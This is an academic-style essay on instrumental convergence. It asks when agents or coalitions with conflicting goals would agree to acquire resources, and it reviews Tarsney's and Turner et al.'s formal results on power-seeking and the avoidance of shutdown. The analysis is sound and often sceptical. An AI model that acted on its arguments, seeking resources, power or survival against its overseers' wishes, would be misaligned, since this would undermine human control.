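# Why subagents with conflicting final goals can unanimously agree to acquire resources

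## Coalitions of goals and decisions by unanimity

A coalition is a composite agent whose choices depend on the goals of several members, who may want different things. Suppose a coalition has two members and owns ten plots of land, each with room for one garden or one library. One member cares only about having as many gardens as possible, and the other only about having as many libraries as possible. They disagree about how to use every plot, because a plot with a garden has no room for a library. But if a neighbour offers them two more plots for free, both have a reason to accept, even before they decide what to build there.

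One argument about artificial agents holds that coalition members with conflicting goals will generally still agree that the coalition should gain resources, keep its options open and survive, because all three help each member pursue its own goal. Most of the terms for examining this argument come from economics.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent likes the outcome. When an agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it compares their *expected utilities*, which are averages of these numbers weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. The gardener's utility is the number of gardens, and the librarian's is the number of libraries. A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it values as a means. Gardens are a final goal for the gardener, while land is an instrumental goal for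 both members and the only thing they agree about.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one member better off and none worse off, each judging by its own utility function. If the coalition has five gardens and five libraries, moving to six of each is a Pareto improvement. So is moving to seven gardens and five libraries, which leaves the librarian no better or worse off. Replacing a library with a garden is not a Pareto improvement, because the librarian loses. Under a *unanimity rule*, the coalition changes course only if no member objects. If members object exactly when a change would lower their own expected utility, the rule allows every Pareto improvement, and the only other changes it allows are those that leave every member exactly as well off as before. The coalition doesn't have to work out how many libraries a garden is worth, but the rule is biased towards the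 present course, which continues whenever even one member would lose by changing it.

### Real parts and sets of utilities

The word "coalition" can refer to a group of separate agents, such as the partners in a firm or the parties in a government, who can bargain, threaten and make promises. It can also refer to a single agent with no parts but with incomplete preferences, which a theorist describes using several utility functions at once.

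The standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Together with a few other axioms, completeness implies that the agent maximises the expected value of a single utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that one might doubt completeness and remarked that without it utility would become something like a vector, but they did not develop the idea. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) later developed it.

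They consider preferences over lotteries, that is, over probability distributions on outcomes. They keep transitivity (if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r). They keep independence, by which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves their ranking as it was. And they keep a form of continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds of the two limits. Completeness they drop. Given a technical condition on the outcomes, which any finite list of outcomes meets, they prove that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

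p is weakly preferred to q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. The agent ranks one lottery above another only when every utility in the set agrees. Where they disagree, it has no preference.

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. The coalition cannot rank six gardens and four libraries, written (6, 4), against (4, 6), since the gardener prefers the first and the librarian the second. Both members prefer (7, 5) to (6, 4), yet the coalition still cannot rank (7, 5) against (4, 6), because (7, 5) has one library fewer. If the coalition were indifferent between (6, 4) and (4, 6), any improvement to one of them would make the coalition prefer it. No single utility function can reproduce this pattern, because it would have to assign (6, 4) and (4, 6) equal utility and would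 then rank (7, 5) above (4, 6).

In the 2002 manuscript of their paper, Dubra and colleagues mention coalitions as one of their motives. In a bargaining game, one may describe a coalition's preferences by a list of utility functions, one for each member. The same formula can therefore describe an agent made of real parts or a single agent with gaps in its preferences. By their uniqueness theorem, two sets of utilities represent the same preferences whenever they generate the same larger set by adding utilities, multiplying them by positive numbers, adding constants and taking limits. If the gardens-and-libraries coalition gains a third member who values gardens and libraries equally, its ranking stays the same, because that member never objects to anything the other two both accept. Counting the gardener's utility double doesn't change the ranking either. An agent's preferences therefore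 don't determine how many members it has, or how strongly one of them feels compared with another.

The manuscript comes closest to the subject of resources in a corollary about money. Suppose an agent always prefers one lottery to another if it gives a better chance of exceeding some sum and no worse a chance of exceeding any other. Dubra and colleagues show that preferences satisfy this condition and the earlier axioms exactly when they can be represented by a suitable set of utilities in which no utility falls as the sum rises and, for any two different sums, at least one utility is higher at the larger. If each utility belongs to a member of a coalition, more money is always a Pareto improvement. The corollary states precisely what it means for a coalition to favor more money unanimously, but it doesn't show that the members of a given coalition do so, which is the point in dispute.

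A coalition could try to avoid this complication by adding its members' utilities into a single total. Dubra and colleagues show that a function of this kind always exists, and they name it after the economist Robert Aumann. Whenever the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the function gives the preferred lottery a higher expected value, so maximising it never leads to an option that the agent ranks below another available one. But the function also ranks pairs about which the agent has no preference, and nobody can tell from the function alone which pairs those are. By choosing the weights in such a total, a coalition would set a rate of exchange between its members' goals, such as the number of libraries that a garden is worth.

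### A committee that orders pizza

The multi-utility theorem provides a ranking of options but no rule for choosing between two options that the ranking leaves unranked. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed such a rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines an agent choosing among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. The agent prefers any topping to none, and both toppings to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has, whereas an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth as long as the swaps were free.

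Wentworth explains the behaviour using a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. Each member scores a pizza 1 if it has the topping they want and 0 if it doesn't, so plain cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and the pizza with both (1, 1). A member approves a change only if their own score does not fall. The first member therefore vetoes a move from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second vetoes the reverse. Both would accept a move from any of the other pizzas to the one with both toppings, because neither member's score would fall.

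Wentworth argues that the same construction works for any preferences that contain no cycles, such as preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C. The options can then be placed in a space of several dimensions so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. Each dimension is the utility of one committee member. The smallest number of dimensions needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, and it is also the size of the smallest committee that can represent them. The pizza preferences have order dimension two, because a single scale would have to rank pepperoni and mushroom or make them equal, and the agent does neither. The order dimension is finite if there are finitely many options, but with infinitely many options the committee may need infinitely many members.

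The absence of loops protects the committee from exploitation. No series of trades can leave it with a pizza it held before and a few pennies less, because some member would have vetoed one of the trades. Keeping the current option when members disagree is therefore a consistent policy, though it makes the outcome depend on history. If the committee starts with plain cheese and is offered pepperoni, it accepts, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. If it is then offered mushroom in exchange, it refuses. If the offers come in the opposite order, it ends up with mushroom. If both pizzas are offered at the same time, the unanimity rule permits either one but doesn't determine which the committee chooses.

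Wentworth regards this dependence on history as a merit, because it makes committees a good model of things such as financial markets. A market's holdings depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, who do not spontaneously vote to redistribute it, so two markets facing identical prices can hold different portfolios because of their different histories. He also makes the bolder conjecture that human behaviour resembles the choices of such a committee more than those of a single maximiser. The construction shows that a committee could produce a given pattern of choices, but this is limited evidence that the agent really has negotiating parts, because an agent with gaps in its preferences and no parts could produce the same pattern.

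Wentworth's post covers only choices without uncertainty, as he acknowledges, and he describes the extension to a committee of expected-utility maximisers as an open problem. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues partly addresses this because it applies to lotteries, but it includes no present option or history, and it computes every member's expected utility from the same probabilities. Neither account covers members who disagree about the probabilities. Wentworth has also revised his view of how well the committee does for itself. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that its members could gain by signing contracts that complete their joint preferences, a claim that *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contests.

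### Instrumental convergence for a single agent

The pizza with both toppings is an easy case for unanimity because it contains what each member wants. Land doesn't contain the gardens or libraries that members want, so explaining why they should want land requires a claim about means. The best-known such claim in the AI literature concerns agents with one goal each.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro first made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. His standard example, developed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning games of chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money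 to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it has reason to pursue both. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues more briefly that someone who wants to play good chess, and would play better with more resources, should try to get them. The argument applies only when more resources would help achieve the goal, and Omohundro claims that more space, time, matter and free energy would help with almost all goals.

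In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considers a robot that should play checkers as well as chess and must decide how to weigh the two. He proposes a single utility function to weigh them. Without one, he argues, an agent can be exploited, like a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps paying to travel in a circle. Wentworth's committee can't be exploited in this way, even though it has no single utility function, because its preferences aren't circular. But Omohundro's account of resources also relies on a single utility function. He expects a rational system to divide resources among its subsystems until a little more would add the same expected utility in each. The gardener and the librarian have no common utility in which to measure what a little more land would add.

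Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis holds that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He argues that mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even an agent that cared only about what happens in one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to build computers that help it plan for that region, or to build defences around it.

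Bostrom qualifies the thesis. Agents that cannot easily acquire resources may find that getting more is not worth the effort, and agents with powerful competitors face strategic complications that he does not claim to understand fully. He also argues that one has to judge a technology's benefits and drawbacks by the final values of a specified agent, which matters a good deal for coalitions. Mechanised looms, for example, made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite handloom weavers, whose skills the looms would make obsolete, may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them.

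The members of a coalition have different final values. The thesis implies that the gardener would want more land if the gardener alone decided what to build, and the same holds for the librarian, but they have to decide unanimously. Suppose the coalition has five gardens and five libraries, and buying two more plots comes with a new building plan for eight gardens and four libraries. A librarian in sole charge could have built twelve libraries on that land, but this plan leaves one fewer library than before, so the librarian would veto the purchase on seeing the plan. For an agent with several goals, the question is therefore when a gain in resources that would serve each goal separately also leaves every member at least as well off once the coalition has used it. The usual argument that it does relies on free disposal, goals that concern only outcomes, fair sharing, similar patience and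 similar beliefs.

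## The argument that more options harm no goal

The argument that a coalition will agree to acquire resources has five premises. The first concerns the coalition's *option set*, which is the set of all outcomes, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about from its current position.

1. The option set after the acquisition contains the option set before it.
2. Members care about outcomes, and not about the acquiring itself.
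3. The coalition will use its new options so that no member's expected utility falls.
4. Members weigh present costs against later gains alike.
5. Members share beliefs about what the acquisition will bring.

Therefore, no member objects to the acquisition.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. If no member's expected utility will fall, members who object only to losses will not object. Premises 4 and 5 ensure that members agree about what counts as a loss, since an impatient or pessimistic member might see a loss where others see a worthwhile investment. Premises 1 and 2 explain how the coalition could satisfy premise 3. If the old options remain, the coalition can do what it would have done anyway, which leaves members who care only about outcomes as well off as before.

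Premise 1 depends on premise 2. Suppose the coalition accepts two free plots of land and leaves them empty. It still has five gardens and five libraries, but it now owns the two plots, and its neighbour doesn't. If the description of an outcome includes who owns what, none of the old outcomes is still available, and premise 1 is false. Premise 2 justifies a coarser description because the members don't care about the details it leaves out.

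### One member choosing from a larger set

Consider a single member who makes all the coalition's choices. Let A be the old option set, B the new one that contains it, and u the member's utility function. The member's *attainable utility* from a set is the highest expected utility that it could reach there if its goal alone directed the choices. If a is the best option in A, then a is also in B, so the best option in B is at least as good as a:

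max of u over B ≥ max of u over A.

The proof doesn't depend on what u rewards. If the number of available plots rises from ten to twelve, a member who wants as many gardens as possible can have twelve instead of ten, and a member who wants exactly three can still have three.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) builds on this fact. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a finite diagram that branches at the agent's choices and at chance events, with each path ending in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice, possibly at random, and so determines a lottery over the outcomes. A position's option set is the set of lotteries the agent can get from there by choosing a strategy. In the simplest sense Tarsney considers, one position gives more power than another if its option set contains every lottery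 in the other's and at least one more.

With three outcomes, these sets can be drawn in a triangle. Suppose the coalition has one undecided plot, which will become a garden, become a library or stay vacant. Each corner of the triangle stands for one of these outcomes with certainty. Every other point is a lottery, and points nearer a corner give that outcome a higher probability. The coalition needs planning permission to build, and half of all applications succeed. It can get (0.5, 0, 0.5) by applying for a garden, (0, 0.5, 0.5) by applying for a library, and (0, 0, 1) by not applying, where the numbers are the probabilities of a garden, a library and a vacant plot. By choosing among these lotteries at random, it can reach every point in the smaller triangle between them. If the coalition then receives money for a good lawyer, who raises the success rate to 80 per cent, two corners of the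 smaller triangle move outwards, to (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2), and the new option set contains the old one.

For any utility function, lotteries with the same expected utility lie on a straight line in the large triangle, and these lines are parallel. A member's attainable utility is the value of the highest-utility line that still touches the option set. The gardener's and the librarian's attainable utilities both rise from 0.5 to 0.8. For a member who wants the plot to stay vacant, attainable utility remains 1.

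### Inclusion and its converse

Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalises the example. If one option set includes another, the maximum attainable utility is at least as high in the larger set for every utility function. If the larger set has any additional options, the maximum is strictly higher for some utility functions. The argument about maxima proves the first claim, but the second requires the separating-hyperplane theorem.

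In two dimensions, the theorem applies to sets that are convex, meaning that they include the whole segment between any two of their points, and closed, meaning that they include their own edges. If a point lies outside such a set, one can draw a straight line with the point on one side and the set on the other. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove this by connecting the point to the nearest point of the set and drawing a line at right angles to that segment. Option sets are convex because agents can randomise between strategies, and closed because a finite tree has finitely many strategies that don't involve randomising.

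One lottery found only in the larger set is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which the coalition can get by hiring the lawyer and tossing a coin to decide what to apply for. The line on which the chance of a vacant plot is 0.5 separates this lottery from the old option set, which only touches the line. This line corresponds to a utility function that assigns 1 to a garden, 1 to a library and 0 to a vacant plot. A member with this function gets an expected utility of 0.8 from the new lottery and at most 0.5 from any old one. Any separating line yields a utility function in this way, because its equation multiplies each of the three probabilities by a number, and those numbers, suitably rescaled, can serve as utilities. With more than three outcomes, a flat surface called a hyperplane replaces the line.

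Tarsney's propositions concern an agent whose goals are unknown. He draws its utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other, gives some probability to every region of possible utilities, and gives none to *uniform* functions, which assign every outcome the same utility. In the example, the member who likes gardens and libraries equally would still prefer the larger set if each of its utilities changed by less than 0.15, so there is a positive probability of drawing a function like it. Since the larger set never lowers the utility an agent can attain, a random agent that breaks ties by chance is more likely than not to choose that set. How much more likely depends on the case. Here, if ties between outcomes have probability zero, there is a one in three chance that the agent likes a vacant plot best and is indifferent between the sets. It then chooses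 the larger set half the time, and otherwise it always does, so the overall probability is 5/6.

A coalition's members have particular goals, so what matters to them is the fact behind these probabilities, that no member choosing alone would do worse with the larger set. The separating-hyperplane theorem also shows that this is guaranteed for every possible goal only if the new set includes the whole old set. If the new set lacks a lottery from the old one, a line separates that lottery from the new set. The utility function defined by that line values the missing lottery above everything still available, so a member with that utility function would object to the change.

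Border's *Support Functions* gives the general fact behind this converse, which is that a closed convex set is the intersection of all the closed half-spaces that include it. A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane. Each utility function defines one such half-space, the set of lotteries whose expected utility is no higher than that function's attainable utility. The attainable utilities of all possible goals therefore determine the whole option set.

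An actual coalition has only a few of the possible goals, so it may not need inclusion. Suppose the lawyer insists that the coalition apply to build something. This removes the lottery (0, 0, 1) from the option set. A member who wanted a vacant plot would object, but the gardener and the librarian would not. Premise 1 is therefore stronger than necessary when the members' goals are known, but it is useful when nobody knows exactly what they want.

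### When every goal strictly gains

Tarsney's Proposition 2 gives a condition under which a larger option set strictly benefits every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The condition, *interiority*, is that the old option set lies inside the new one without touching its edge, so from any old lottery the agent can now move a short distance in every direction. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others can then take its best old lottery and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. If the shift is small enough, the resulting lottery is in the new set, and the agent prefers it to everything in the old set. A random agent therefore chooses the larger set with probability 1.

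Money for a lawyer doesn't meet this condition, because (0, 0, 1) is a corner of both sets. Interiority fails whenever an old lottery rules out some outcome, because the agent can't make that outcome less likely. But suppose the town council will decide the plot's use by drawing lots, with a chance of 1/3 for each use, and the coalition gains the power to raise any one of these chances to 1/2, lowering the other two to 1/4. The old option set is a point in the middle of the large triangle, and the new one is a triangle around it. A member's attainable utility rises by a quarter of the difference between its highest utility and its average utility over the three outcomes. This is positive unless all three utilities are equal, so even the member who wants a vacant plot gains.

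Both propositions rely on premise 2, because they assume that utility depends only on final outcomes. Tarsney remarks that some agents may be averse to seeking power as such, but that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power-seeking. That may preserve the claim that random agents tend to seek power, but it doesn't show that a coalition would agree to acquire resources under a unanimity rule, since one averse member can block the acquisition.

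He also concedes that inclusion and interiority are very demanding conditions, since most choices open some possibilities and close off others. They come closest to holding when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. He considers looser comparisons in three further propositions, the last of which shows that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents under every distribution he allows.

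### Survival, information and resources

A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. If the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, its option set if it survives contains its option set if destroyed. Tarsney says this takes "a modicum of idealization". An idle machine would have to affect the world exactly as a missing one would, but it still occupies space and may alarm people nearby. He adds that survival typically satisfies interiority too, except where the lottery that follows destruction lies on the edge of what the agent could achieve alive.

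In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose the gardener can build on a northern or a southern site, and one of them is going to flood. The southern site floods with probability 0.6, and the northern one with probability 0.4. Without more information, the gardener builds in the north and has a 0.6 chance of keeping the garden. If a free survey reveals which site will flood, the chance rises to 1. In general, let P(E) be the probability of a survey result E, and EU(X | E) the expected utility of act X given that result. Then:

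value of choosing now = max over X of Σ P(E) EU(X | E)

value of looking first = Σ P(E) max over X of EU(X | E)

Both sums run over the possible results. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all of them, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each, so the second value is never lower. It is higher whenever no single act is best for every possible result.

Tarsney points out that this is a case of inclusion, because an agent can always look at the evidence and then ignore it. Before the survey, the gardener can build in the north, which gives the garden a 0.6 chance of surviving, or in the south, which gives it a 0.4 chance. The survey keeps both strategies and adds two more, building on the dry site (a chance of 1) and building on the wet one (a chance of 0). The gardener can also choose among the four at random. A member who wanted the garden to flood would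 gain exactly as much from the survey as the gardener does.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists what Good's proof assumes. Looking at the evidence must use up nothing the agent values, and it must not affect the relevant facts or the acts available. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. A "compulsive loser", who learns correctly but then picks the worst act, would be better off not looking. Skyrms also explains that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory because deciding to look can itself be bad news, and that theory rates an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it.

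In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but would spoil the novel by finding out who the villain is. This case violates premise 1, because reading the novel in suspense is an option only before they find out.

In another of Schwarz's cases, which is harder to classify, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that a person would look out of the window to check for rain, and $2 in a white box if she predicted otherwise. The person thinks both predictions equally likely. Without looking, they take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If they do look, they become confident that the predictor predicted they would, and take the black box, which by their earlier estimate is worth only 50 cents. The white box is still available after looking, but they no longer choose it, and an option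 is worth having only if whoever chooses later will use it well.

Tarsney's argument is least secure when applied to all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power. These resources satisfy interiority if they help an agent achieve whatever it wants, but he admits that this assumption involves "quite a bit of idealization". For example, money for a lawyer makes gardens and libraries more likely but doesn't help a member who wants a vacant plot. Tarsney defends such idealisations by comparing his results with Good's theorem, which is informative even though information is almost never completely free.

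### Paying and gambling for more options

Strict gains matter because they determine what a member would give up to get more options. Tarsney imagines an agent that can either settle for a smaller option set A or gamble on getting a larger one, B. The gamble leads to a bad outcome o with probability p, and otherwise to B. Writing u(A) and u(B) for the attainable utilities, the agent should gamble if

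p < (u(B) − u(A)) / (u(B) − u(o)).

Under interiority, u(B) exceeds u(A) for every non-uniform utility function, so every agent with such a function would accept a small enough risk to get B instead of A. If only inclusion holds, u(B) may equal u(A), and then no risk is worth taking.

Suppose that an attempt to influence the council might backfire and leave the plot vacant for certain. The gardener has a 1/3 chance of a garden now and would have a 1/2 chance with the influence, so the gardener would accept any risk of backfiring below 1/3. Another member assigns a utility of 1 to a garden, 0.8 to a library and 0 to a vacant plot. This member's expected utility is 0.6 now and would be 0.7 with the influence, so this member would accept only risks below 1/7. At a risk of 1/4, the gardener would gamble and the other member would veto the attempt. If gaining the influence instead meant a certain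 loss of utility, the gardener would accept a loss of less than 1/6 of a unit and the other member a loss of less than 0.1. Members who all want a larger option set may still disagree about what it is worth, and under a unanimity rule the least willing member sets the limit. A certain loss or a risk also breaks premise 1, because it takes away something that the coalition could have had by declining.

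### Choosing alone and choosing jointly

All of these results consider one member at a time, as if that member alone chose from the whole option set. With influence over the council, the gardener choosing alone could get a 1/2 chance of a garden, and the librarian choosing alone could get a 1/2 chance of a library. But the coalition has only one plot, and no available lottery gives both of them a 1/2 chance, because the two chances can add up to at most 3/4.

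A coalition's *realised profile* is the list of utilities its members get from what it actually does. Before the coalition gains influence, the profile is (1/3, 1/3), with the gardener's chance first. If it then tosses a coin to decide which member to favour, the profile becomes (3/8, 3/8), and both gain. If it instead favours the gardener outright, the profile is (1/2, 1/4), and the librarian is worse off than before the coalition gained influence.

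Backing the garden can meet the usual standard for joint decisions, which is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is available. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* starts from the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that when an agent acts for several people who share the same beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. If the gardener's weight is 0.6 and the librarian's 0.4, backing the garden raises the weighted sum from 0.33 to 0.4, the highest available. The choice is Pareto optimal among the new options, but it isn't a Pareto improvement on the old position, so a librarian who foresees it will veto the acquisition.

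Sometimes no use of the influence would benefit both members. If the librarian is replaced by a member whose only goal is that the plot not become a garden, interiority still holds, and either member would gain by choosing alone how to use the influence. But any change in the chance of a garden harms one of them, so both could accept the influence only if the coalition's use of it left that chance at 1/3.

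The forum post *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* argues that large and varied groups should collaborate on instrumentally convergent subgoals, since those are useful to every member. But it assumes that the members' goals do not conflict. It also suggests that groups may prefer resources they can share freely, such as administrator credentials, to resources they must split, such as money. Members must also split land and influence over a single plot.

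A similar gap appears inside a single agent with several goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help achieve many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. He says money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

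Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will not change and that they will keep maximising them at every later choice. A coalition member can't assume this, because the coalition makes the later choices. In this respect the librarian is like Skyrms's compulsive loser, who has reason to avoid information because of what he will do with it. The librarian may also prefer that someone shut the coalition down if it is going to turn its libraries into gardens, however many options the coalition would have by surviving.

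Premise 1 guarantees that the coalition can use its new options harmlessly, by doing what it would have done without them. Premise 3 requires that it choose this or something at least as good for every member. A unanimity rule would ensure this if it also governed how the coalition used what it acquired, and if the old lottery remained the result when members disagreed. The librarian could then veto backing the garden. If disagreement led to something else, or if the coalition settled its later choices by weights, majority votes or a bargaining solution from economics, a member could lose from an acquisition that enlarged everyone's options.

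## Power as average attainable utility across many goals

Most acquisitions close off some old options. A coalition that trades one plot for two others gains some options and loses others. Its new option set doesn't contain its old one, so the argument from larger sets no longer applies. The two positions can still be compared by their *average power*, which is the utility attainable from a position, averaged over a distribution of goals.

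*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known definition of power as average attainable utility. It calls this quantity POWER and uses it to study which actions would be best for most of the goals an AI agent might have.

### What POWER measures

Turner and colleagues describe the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the training of agents by reward. The model has a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as reward whenever it is in that state. The agent multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so a reward two steps away has weight γ².

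V*_R(s, γ) stands for the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent starting in state s could collect. In other words, it is the attainable utility of goal R from s. The definition is then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Each reward function gets its own best plan before the averaging, as if the agent learned its goal on arriving in s and then pursued it perfectly.

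Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state. The agent collects that reward whatever it does next, so it has no bearing on how much the agent controls. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), a sum that grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards and stays finite however patient the agent is.

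Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of several end states, which it can never leave. If it picks an end state with reward x, it collects x at every later step, so the weighted average is x. POWER is then the expected reward of the best end state within reach. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n rewards is below x with probability xⁿ, because all n must be below x, and its expected value is n/(n + 1). This is 1/2 for one end state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Each additional end state adds less than the one before, with the second adding 1/6, the third 1/12 and the tenth 1/110.

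Turner and colleagues use the same uniform rewards in an example where an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. After shutdown, its POWER is 1/2. In the right-hand room it can settle in either of two states, and its POWER there is 2/3. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can settle in only one and must leave the other after each visit. From the state where it can settle, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, because a more patient agent loses more when it can't stay in the better state.

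The definition assumes that the agent can find the best plan for any goal. Some sequence of actions would have a person buy a winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a variant that uses the best plan the agent knows about. Under this variant, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better position.

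### Copies, permutations and "most" goals

A state's POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has as much POWER as any state can. It usually has less, and Turner and colleagues make "usually" precise by comparing each goal with its permutations, which rearrange the same rewards among the states.

Suppose the coalition holds a permit to build a garden on its plot and can exchange it for a permit to build either a library or a playground. The old option set is {garden}, and the new one is {library, playground}. Swapping the labels "garden" and "library" turns the old set into {library}, which is part of the new set, so the new set *contains a copy* of the old one. In the full definition, the sets consist of visit distributions, which record the discounted time the agent would spend in each state under a given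 plan. The relabelling may swap several pairs of states but must leave all other states unchanged.

A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, among the permutations of any reward function, at least as many satisfy the claim as satisfy its opposite. Suppose a member assigns 1 to a garden, 0.6 to a library and 0 to a playground. Of the six ways to arrange these numbers, two put the garden first, and the member would then rather keep the old permit. With the other four, the member would prefer the exchange. Turner and colleagues apply the same test to whole distributions of reward functions.

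The proof pairs each goal that favours the garden permit with one that favours the new permit. The partner goal is made by swapping the rewards for the garden and the library. The library is then the best outcome, so the new permit is better. Different goals have different partners, so the goals that favour the garden permit cannot outnumber those that favour the new one. Turner and colleagues use this method to prove that if the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most distributions over reward functions. If the agent also has no other way to reach the states in question, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions too.

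Turner and colleagues obtain a broader result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For any given end state, most reward functions favour ending up elsewhere if other end states are available. Such models often represent shutdown as an end state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with its rules kept but its score discarded. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas a living player can reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive for now.

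These counts give every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and much of the later criticism concerns this point.

### A higher average and a veto

Exchanging the garden permit for the other permit raises average power from 1/2 to 2/3 when rewards are independent and uniform. But attainable utility falls from 1 to 0 for a member who values only gardens. Under a unanimity rule, that member vetoes the exchange no matter how much the average rises.

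A larger coalition is more likely to include someone who objects. If members' goals are independent draws from the uniform distribution, and each member judges the exchange as if they alone would choose what to build, each accepts with probability 2/3. Two members both accept with probability 4/9, and ten all accept with probability below 2 per cent. A large coalition can therefore be very unlikely to approve an exchange that most goals favour.

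Even a single agent doesn't always choose the position with more POWER. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. The same numbers arise on a one-way road that passes a hill, then a mill, then a harbour. The coalition can join the road at the hill or the mill and settle at any place it reaches. For a very patient coalition, POWER is close to 3/4 at the hill, which gives access to all three places, and close to 2/3 at the mill, which gives access to only two. But joining at the hill is best only if the hill is the best place to settle. Otherwise, it only delays the coalition's arrival at the mill or the harbour.

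Acquiring resources can be a similar detour, since it takes time that an agent could spend on its goal. Turner and colleagues therefore only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They add that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from other agents. They also note that trained agents are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

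### Permuted options in Tarsney's framework

Tarsney also compares option sets by relabelling, but his agents care only about final outcomes and can choose among lotteries. One position has at least as much power as another by *permuted inclusion* if relabelling the outcomes can turn the second position's option set into a subset of the first's. His Proposition 3 states that a random agent is then at least as likely to choose the first position as the second.

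An agent need not be more likely to choose a position that has strictly more power, in the sense of higher average attainable utility across many goals. Suppose the agent can accept a lottery that gives a garden with probability 1/2, a library with probability 1/3 and a vacant plot with probability 1/6, written (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Alternatively, it can take a position that lets it choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping gardens and libraries turns the single lottery into the first of these two, so the position with a choice has more power. But a vacant plot has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent's decision depends only on whether it prefers gardens or libraries. It accepts the single lottery if it prefers gardens and takes the position with a choice if it prefers libraries, and the two preferences are equally likely.

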